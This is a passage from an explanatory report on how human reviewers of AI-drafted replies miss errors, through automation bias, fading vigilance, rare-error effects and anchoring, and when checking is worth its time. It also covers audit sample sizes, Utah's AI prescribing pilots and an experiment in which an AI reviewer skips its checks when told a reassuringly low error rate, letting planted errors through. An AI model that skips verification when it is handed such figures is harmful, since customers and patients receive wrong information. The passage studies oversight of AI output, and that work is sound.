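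Time pressure could still explain why employees rarely edited the suggestions they used. At Alibaba, employees could send a suggestion with one click, but to edit it they had to copy it into the chat box, change the text and then send it. The Dutch clinicians had to open every draft in an editor before sending it, so changing a word took little extra effort. No study here compared different editing steps with the same drafts and staff, but the difference in effort is large enough that a low edit rate isn't good evidence that employees approved of the drafts.

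## Why reviewers pass errors they could have caught

Many errors get through because reviewers skip a lookup, but some reviewers will approve a wrong draft even when the facts are on the screen. Suppose the shop now displays the order date and the 30-day rule beside every draft, and the model still drafts a reply offering the kettle customer a full refund after five weeks. A reviewer could see the mistake in a few seconds, but some will click Send anyway.

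Psychologists have studied four causes of such misses, mostly in cockpits, X-ray rooms and laboratories.

| Cause | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts the draft because a machine produced it | The reviewer finds the problem when working without the machine |
| Declining vigilance | The reviewer's attention drops as the shift goes on | The reviewer catches an error at nine and misses a similar one at four |
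| Low-prevalence effect | The reviewer misses a larger share of errors because errors are rare | The reviewer catches a larger share once errors become common |
| Anchoring | The reviewer starts from the draft's answer and moves too little away from it | The reviewer gives a different answer when writing before seeing the draft |

Several of these can affect the same click.

### Automation bias

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments. The instruments were always correct and in view. Students with the computer missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, compared with about 3% for students without it. They also followed its wrong instructions about two thirds of the time.

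Researchers call it an omission error when a reviewer passes a draft that ignores Mr Hale's overheating battery, and a commission error when the reviewer sends him the 60-day refund window with the 30-day rule in view. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links a related problem, complacency, to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Alibaba's employees work in those conditions because they handle several chats at once.

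*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language-model advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every physician had taken it.

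*EduPanel* (2026) had experts check a language model's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted among them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and their accuracy suffered about equally.

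### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias come from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

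| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misread more than half the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

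These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, with no unaided readings as a baseline. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right unaided, their gap combines a 40-point drop from wrong suggestions with a 20-point gain from right ones.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have that baseline. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but experience seems to have protected readers more here than in mammography.

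Reviewers can also miss errors that a machine fails to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without AI, but 39% when they worked with it. With AI, they also looked at those cases less often and for less time. A company that uses guardrails should expect something similar, since a draft without a warning flag can look as if it has already passed a check.

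The size of the mammography effect doesn't carry over to customer replies. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. Assigning a BI-RADS category also takes judgement, whereas a reviewer who compares "60 days" with "30 days" can see that they contradict each other.

A closer parallel to reading mammograms is reviewing a draft that tells a patient to wait when she should go to hospital, because the reviewer also has to weigh medical signs against a confident suggestion. Reviewing drafts is riskier in one respect, because a reviewer can click Send without reading the draft, whereas a radiologist has to choose a category.

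### Declining vigilance

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists three explanations for such declines: the task exhausts people's capacity to process information, its repetitiveness makes them mindless, or they get tired.

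A reviewer who spends a minute on each draft reaches Mackworth's half hour after 30 drafts, with 450 left in an eight-hour day. But reading and editing messages is more varied than watching a pointer, so the decline may be slower.

Of the four causes, this one has the least evidence from people checking model-written text. The radiologists in the mammography experiment read faster as the session went on, which could be fading attention or just practice. The rise in unedited suggestions at Alibaba is ambiguous in the same way, and it happened over four weeks rather than over hours.

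### Rare errors

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation that people searching for something rare demand stronger evidence before reporting it and give up sooner.

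The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a game that imitates airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Some of these misses happen because people answer too soon. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% of the pictures did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Many had seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. A reviewer who notices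 a wrong refund window just after clicking Send has made the same mistake, but the customer already has the message.

Besides haste, the rarity of errors can lead reviewers to miss them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students judged whether a white blood cell was cancerous. Each picture showed a single cell, so nobody could miss it by ending a search early. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because each student was more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell. A second reviewer who sees the same mostly good drafts may therefore add less than a company expects.

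None of these experiments used text, and the pace matters. Fleck and Mitroff cite a study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, a pace similar to that of a reviewer who reads a draft properly, while people in the search experiment took under three seconds. So the effect is most likely where reviewers click quickly. Reviewers can also miss errors that aren't rare. About a quarter of the ratings in the *EduPanel* analysis concerned planted errors, and the experts still missed most of those errors.

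### Anchoring on the draft

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after 65. People adjusted their estimates away from the wheel's number, which they knew was irrelevant, but not far enough.

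*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score appeared relevant and people anchored on it, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

A reviewer who is given a complete draft may never form a different answer. The cataract surgeon who disagreed with the draft's advice on hair-washing but kept it was plausibly anchored by the draft. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two candidate answers helped them on the 46 questions the model had got right, but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

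These results don't isolate the effect of good prose. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust a model more than they should, but found no study that tested this directly. Anchoring also seems to have a limit. The *EduPanel* experts, who had ratings of their own, revised only 21% of them when the model's assessment was wrong and 17% when it was right. Reviewers of customer replies usually see the draft before they have thought of an answer, so they have less of their own judgment to rely on.

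### Whether a better model makes a worse reviewer

If people miss rare errors more often, improving the model could make its reviewers worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. A better model makes fewer errors.
2. Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they have less reason to look for them.
3. The share of errors that reviewers catch therefore falls.
4. Review becomes less useful as the model improves, and the result may even be worse than with the old model.

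Naito uses the effect of rarity to answer the objection that more accurate models will need less supervision. The last step is the doubtful one, because a falling catch rate doesn't mean that more errors escape. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the final error rate as

p × (1 − q)

where *p* is the model's error rate and *q* is the share of errors that the person corrects. Suppose the shop's old model gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong and reviewers catch 70%, so 30 errors escape. A new model gets 20 wrong and the reviewers, now less alert, catch only 40%. Twelve errors escape. The reviewers have become much worse, and customers still receive fewer than half as many wrong replies.

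The search experiments show the same pattern. Applying Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates, without the correction key, to 1,000 pictures gives these totals:

| Pictures with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 |
| 100 | 19% | 19 |
| 20 | 31% | 6 |

The total number of missed errors can rise if the model improves only a little and the reviewers relax a lot. If the new model gets 50 drafts wrong and the reviewers catch 30%, 35 errors escape instead of 30. But once the model makes fewer than 30 errors per 1,000 drafts, the shop is better off than before even if its reviewers catch nothing, provided they don't add errors of their own. This counts all errors equally, and fewer errors could still do more harm if most of them are like the overheating battery.

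For the field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, spent less time on each résumé, and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. Reviewers of routine replies may have less to contribute than recruiters did, so relaxing may reduce their accuracy less.

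*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. In this model, better AI always improves the joint result if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overestimate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range better AI makes the joint result worse.

Higher volume can also cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. A shop that lets a better model draft three times as many replies could likewise end up sending more bad ones.

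### Reviewers who distrust the model

People also reject good advice from algorithms, especially after seeing a mistake, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Tsai and colleagues summarise research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make an error became less willing to use it, although it predicted outcomes much better than humans did. Labels can also affect people's judgements. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated.

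Distrust is sometimes reasonable. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* that trust in the AI fell among 94 radiographers and students, but the AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

Physicians have also failed to benefit from advice that was better than their own judgement. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the older model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why access didn't help more, but they suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

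Experts don't always check less carefully when a machine helps them. Tsai and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists checking whether bottles held the right pills. With AI advice, the pharmacists looked at the picture of the pills as often as they did without it, and when the advice was wrong they looked at the original pictures for longer. The researchers had raised the AI's error rate from under 2% to 21% to get enough mistakes to study, so pharmacists may be less careful with a tool that is almost always right.

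Experienced customer-service staff also often ignore suggestions, as Alibaba's best-rated employees did in about four fifths of their chats. This protects customers from errors in the unused drafts but reveals little about how carefully these employees check the drafts they do use. Reviewers become wary only after learning of a mistake. If nobody tells the reviewer that the kettle customer never got her refund, the reviewer will keep believing that the draft promising it was good.

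### Failing to notice and deciding not to look

An inattentive reviewer reads "60 days" next to "30 days" and doesn't notice the difference. Another reviewer has approved 300 good drafts in a row, knows that the shop measures speed, and decides not to read the next one. Both send Mr Hale the wrong refund window, but the second reviewer chose not to check, which may be sensible for an employee paid for speed.

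Yin and colleagues analyse this choice. Suppose careful reading catches 70% of errors but takes effort that the employee values at 10p per draft, and the shop pays a bonus for every correct reply. If the model gets one draft in ten wrong, careful reading raises the chance of a correct reply by seven percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £1.43 to make the effort worthwhile. If the model gets one in 100 wrong, the gain is only 0.7 points and the bonus must be at least £14.29. They prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. They assume the employee cares only about pay and effort, but many real employees also care about the customer or fear blame.

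Weak incentives may explain part of the evidence for automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias had experts do a task from their own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

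But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were experts too, reading a familiar kind of image, and they still followed wrong suggestions. The two explanations are hard to separate even with good data. In the eye-tracking study, readers who looked less at the cancers may have lost concentration, or they may have decided that the AI had already looked.

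## How much checking is worth its time

Sometimes it is right not to read a draft. The threshold for routing drafts by confidence was already set by weighing the time a review takes against the harm an error does, but on the assumption that every review takes the same time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a reviewer should spend on an AI-written draft and when to skip the check. The method comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

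### The search model

Koopman considered a searcher who looks steadily for something without knowing where it is. As long as the searcher hasn't found it, each second brings the same small chance of success. If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V seconds is then

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where exp is the exponential function and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 20 seconds, a reviewer finds 22% of errors in five seconds, 39% in ten and 95% in a minute. Each extra second finds fewer errors than the one before, because the reviewer has already found many of them.

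The model needs three more quantities. The draft error rate, q, is the share of drafts that contain an error. R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer has found, and c is the cost of an error that escapes, such as the time people later spend sorting it out. With every cost in seconds, the average cost of a draft is

V + q × (share found) × R + q × (share missed) × c

One more second of checking costs a second. If it turns up an error, it saves c − R, because somebody repairs the draft instead of dealing with the consequences. At the start of a check, the chance that the next second turns up an error is q/κ. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q × (c − R)/κ is greater than one, or in other words if

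q > κ/(c − R)

Below this threshold, the reviewer should not check the reply. Above it, the reviewer should keep checking until another second is no longer worth the time, which happens after κ × ln(q ÷ threshold) seconds, where ln is the natural logarithm.

### An example from the shop

Suppose the shop's reviewers need 20 seconds on average to find an error and 60 to repair it. An error they miss takes up 1,200 seconds (20 minutes), so catching one saves 1,140 seconds, not counting the time spent checking. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 1,140, or 1.75%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, that rate is 2.85 times the threshold, and the best length for a check is 20 × ln(2.85), or about 21 seconds.

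| Length of check | Errors found | Drafts sent with an error | Average cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% | 60 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 22% | 3.9% | 52 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 39% | 3.0% | 48 seconds |
| 21 seconds | 65% | 1.75% | 44 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 78% | 1.1% | 46 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 0.2% | 66 seconds |

A one-minute check finds nearly every error, but it takes more total time than not checking, counting both the review and the time lost to errors. Near the best length, that total changes little. A 30-second check adds less than two seconds per draft to the total compared with a 21-second check, and lets through over a third fewer errors. A shop that isn't sure how much time its errors take up would do well to choose the longer of the two.

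### Why a better model may not reduce escaped errors

If reviewers always check for the best length of time, improving the model saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers. This holds until the model's error rate falls below the threshold at which checking is worth the time.

| Model's error rate | Best check | Errors found | Drafts sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
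| 20% | 49 seconds | 91% | 1.75% |
| 10% | 35 seconds | 82% | 1.75% |
| 5% | 21 seconds | 65% | 1.75% |
| 2% | 3 seconds | 12% | 1.75% |
| 1% | None | 0% | 1.0% |

Reviewers stop when the chance that a draft still has an undetected error falls to 1.75%, because another second of checking would then cost more than it saves. This threshold depends on κ, R and c, not on the model's error rate. With a worse model, reviewers start further above the threshold and take longer to reach it.

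These imaginary reviewers find a smaller share of errors because they check less as checking becomes less useful. The decline resembles what happens when people pay less attention because errors are rare, but these reviewers never lose concentration.

The result depends on the company shortening its checks. If the shop kept the 21-second check after moving to a model with a 2% error rate, only 0.7% of drafts would go out wrong. Compared with the three-second check, the net loss would be equivalent to about six seconds per draft, after counting the errors avoided, so a company can choose to pass the improvement on to its customers. It can also make errors quicker to find. With the original 5% error rate, halving κ to ten seconds would halve the escaped errors and shorten the best check to 17 seconds.

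Lijo also considers reviewers who stop reading at the first error they find. Unexpectedly, the escape rate then rises slightly as the model improves. With the shop's numbers, cutting the model's error rate from 20% to 2% would raise the share of drafts sent with an error from 1.4% to 1.75%.

### The cost of trusting the model too much

Suppose a reviewer believes that 0.5% of drafts are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. Because 0.5% is below the threshold, the reviewer checks nothing. The shop saves 21 seconds of checking and 2 seconds of repairs on each draft, so its time records improve. But the average time each draft takes from everyone involved, including customers, rises from 44 seconds to 60. At 600 drafts an hour, that adds up to 2.7 hours lost for each hour the system runs, and customers receive 30 wrong replies an hour instead of about 11.

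Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is the time saved by skipping the check divided by the resulting increase in the error rate. Here that is 23 seconds ÷ 3.25%, or about 12 minutes. Skipping the check saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than that to deal with. The figure is useful to report because each company can compare it with the time its own errors take.

Lijo calculates the same figure for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, so using it saved time overall only if a wrong answer wasted less than about 49 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. They may also have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them.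 The published data can't separate the two explanations.

Trusting a model too little also wastes time. When a model's error rate is far above the threshold, a reviewer who believes it is ten times better than it is loses 6.7 × κ per draft, while one who believes it is ten times worse loses only 1.4 × κ. Lijo therefore recommends erring towards suspicion. That advice doesn't hold for the shop, whose 5% error rate is less than three times the threshold. Too much trust there loses at most 16 seconds a draft, but a reviewer who believed that half the drafts were wrong would check each one for 67 seconds and lose 28 seconds a draft.

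### When the customer pays for the error

Those totals count everyone's time equally, but the shop pays for the reviewer's time and not the customer's. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 seconds lost to an escaped error are the shop's and the other 900 are the customer's, spent writing again, waiting and perhaps arguing. If the shop counts only its own time, its threshold is 20 ÷ (300 − 60), or 8.3%. With 5% of drafts wrong, it would spend the least time by checking nothing.

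Compared with the 21-second check, this saves the shop 13 seconds a draft, but its customers lose 29. The net loss is again 16 seconds, the same as if the reviewer had wrongly believed the error rate was 0.5%. An outsider couldn't tell from the approval log whether a shop overrates its model or knows its error rate and lets its customers lose the time.

Measuring c in seconds is also a simplification. It works for a reply about a late refund, but not for one about an overheating battery, where a small chance of a fire could matter more than all the time in the calculation.

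### When the evidence is not on the screen

Reviewers can't find an error when the evidence is in a record or policy that nobody opens, but the search formula assumes they will find every error given enough time. Suppose reviewers can detect only half of the shop's errors from what is on the screen. The chance of finding an error then levels off at 50%, and at least 2.5% of drafts go out wrong however long the reviewer looks. Each second of checking is also worth half as much, so the threshold doubles to 3.5%. The best checking time falls to seven seconds, which leaves errors in 4.3% of all drafts.

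In this situation, a better model helps customers. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of drafts sent with an error falls from 6.8% to 4.3%, because the model also makes fewer of the errors that reviewers could not have seen.

Lookups don't fit the formula well either, because a reviewer who opens the returns policy learns nothing for 20 seconds and then knows the answer. Looking up a single claim is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 20 ÷ 1,140, which is again 1.75%. The shop could therefore set a rule for each kind of claim. If the model gets 3% of refund windows and 0.1% of order dates wrong, reviewers would always look up refund windows and never look up order dates.

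The model also assumes at most one important error per draft, but the reply to Mr Hale had four. Lijo tried other detection curves and found that the formula for the best length no longer held. The result about trust was more robust, since in all 12 comparisons, reviewers who overrated the language model spent no more time than well-informed ones and let through at least as many errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

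Lijo tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs that each gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The model's only tool was a lookup that showed one line of a company's accounts, and checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

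When Lijo told the model the true error rate, the model largely followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line every time. The search formula predicts a gradual increase in checking, but the model almost never did a partial check, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

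In the main test of trust, 30% of 40 briefs contained an error, but the model was told the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of its 40 reviews. Nine of the 12 errors escaped, leaving wrong figures in 22.5% of all briefs. When the model was told the true rate, no errors escaped. Too much trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed these errors because it hadn't looked. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A company that uses one model to check another's drafts should probably keep reassuring accuracy figures out of the instructions.

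The experiment did not test the prediction about better models. A full check found every planted error, so no errors escaped at the error rates where the model always checked. The experiment also used only one reviewing model, which had been told exactly what errors cost. Human reviewers rarely get such a figure and have to estimate it from the drafts they see.

### What it takes to justify stopping

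Before a company stops checking, it has to check enough drafts to show that its error rate is below the threshold. Suppose it picks n drafts at random, verifies every claim in them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The company can then say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n.

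| Clean audits | Highest error rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 170 | 1.75% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shop needs 170 clean audits to get down to its threshold. At 125 seconds for a full check, that is about six hours' work, which is not much for a system that writes 600 drafts an hour.

By the shop's own arithmetic, a model with a true error rate of 1% is good enough to go unchecked, but it has only an 18% chance of getting through 170 audits without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 84%. If one error turns up, the shop needs about 270 audits in total to support the same limit. It can't throw away the failed batch and start again, because with enough attempts even a poor model will pass by chance. The result applies only to the kind of message the shop audited, and it goes out of date when the model or a policy changes.

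Lijo's experiment included a case where it was justified to stop checking. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which suggests an error rate below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. Having Sonnet review Haiku's briefs cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone, with no gain in accuracy.

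The reviewer who stops reading after 300 good drafts in a row hasn't necessarily met this standard, because they only found those drafts plausible. The 1% limit from 3/300 assumes they would have caught every error. If auditors notice half of all errors, 170 clean audits support a limit of 3.5%, and the shop needs about 340 to reach 1.75%. If auditors can't see a certain kind of error at all, no number of clean audits will rule it out.

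### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is loosening human review in stages for an AI system that writes prescriptions. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there on 5 October 2026. Its software assesses adults with acne from a questionnaire and photographs and can prescribe topical treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. The details below come from the company's announcement, as quoted in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026).

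| Patients | What physicians do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | Human in the loop |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | After-the-fact audit of all cases |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with an escalation or side effect | After-the-fact audit, mostly by sample |

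Accounts of the last stage differ. Bruce's article in Becker's Hospital Review describes weekly samples, while the announcement describes a 10% sample each month. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

If physicians agreed with all of the first 100 prescriptions, this would support a disagreement rate of at most 3%, and 500 without a disagreement would support at most 0.6%. The pilot's target is looser. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, even though the true rate could still be about 10%. That may be acceptable for acne, where many disagreements could be about which of two suitable creams to use. Less checking is justified when errors do little harm, but the same standard would be much too loose for heart medicines.

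The requirement of no serious adverse events adds little at first. Even if none of a hundred patients has one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be alarming for a skin cream. In the first stage, physicians can also stop bad prescriptions before anybody uses them, so the result reflects both the software and the physicians.

According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the software had handled all of them correctly, they would support an error rate of at most about 0.03%, which would be far stronger evidence than the pilot's first stage. But their value as evidence depends on how many the software got right, who judged them and how closely they resembled real patients' cases.

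The state has also partly addressed who pays for errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. Nolla, which saves the physicians' time, therefore bears more of c, though a patient still has to notice the harm and pursue a claim.

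An earlier pilot in Utah shows how much an audit's result depends on the auditors. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and physicians review the renewals during the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. A second physician looked at the rest, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of all cases. The software would miss a 95% target like Nolla's by the first count but meet it by the second. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

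The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so even the 97% reflects only what they could see. If the software failed to ask about another medicine a patient was taking, both physicians could approve a dangerous renewal, and the audit would count it as correct.

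## Ways to make a short check catch more

In the search model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the number of errors that reach customers. A company can try to shorten the search by putting the evidence next to each claim, directing the reviewer's attention, running an automated check first, or changing how the reviewer works. Most trials of these methods used text other than customer replies, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

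### Evidence that lets the reviewer verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person judge an AI's answer only if it lets the person verify that answer. In the paper's example, a person who is told only that a maze has a way out has to solve the maze to check. If the software also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. Similarly, if a draft reply tells a customer that there is a 30-day limit on returns, the reviewer can verify this from the line of the returns policy that sets the limit, but not from a paragraph about how the model weighed the policy.

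Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where people could use the explanation to verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They never clearly did so in the other 24, where the explanation didn't allow verification. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the split is weaker evidence than it looks.

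Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) tested the idea directly in a later trial at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. They had 162 people check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Each person could open one kind of supporting information.

| Supporting information | Average time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
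|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| The three most relevant passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and overall accuracy that Irons and colleagues report. People with the explanation were fastest and trusted the AI more, but they let through more than half of the wrong answers. This problem was not visible in overall accuracy, because these people also accepted nearly all the right answers and the three groups' totals did not differ significantly.

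The passages saved 13 seconds without making people miss more errors, but people who saw them rejected more correct answers. The explanations may have been unusually persuasive, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. Even so, a shop should show its reviewers the text of the policy and leave out the model's argument that the draft complies.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters judged whether sentences written by the model Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences where a checking model was unsure, showing raters quotations and search results raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the checking model's verdict and reasoning, they followed wrong verdicts too often.

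The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the raters had more practice. In that round, seeing the checking model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. An experienced reviewer may likewise gain little from seeing a 30-day rule she already knows. But she can't know from experience what Mr Hale paid for his drill bits, so the order line should remain useful.

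### Values filled in from the record

Software can also fill in the figure so that the model never writes it. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the model writes the name of a data field where a value should go. For the shop, the model would write "We will refund `order.price_paid`", and an ordinary program would replace the field name with £20.00. The reviewer could move the cursor over the amount to see which field it came from. The program could also do arithmetic, such as subtracting a discount from a list price.

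Two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose the right field more than 99% of the time when summarising basketball games. Sixty people then checked such summaries, some with a planted wrong number, against a table of statistics. When the summaries linked to fields in the table, people took 20% less time and found the task easier, but they were no better at spotting errors. The shop could use the saved time for another lookup, but the trial gives no reason to expect faster checking alone to catch more errors.

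Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that a correct value can also appear in a wrong sentence. If the program correctly fills in "30 days" but the model writes "you have 30 days from today", a customer who bought the drill three weeks ago gets the wrong deadline. It would be safer to have the program calculate and fill in the last date for returns.

People also seldom open links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, yet hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most systems still got satisfaction scores above four out of five. The study was small, but its participants had been told to assess accuracy, whereas a busy reviewer may only want to finish the queue.

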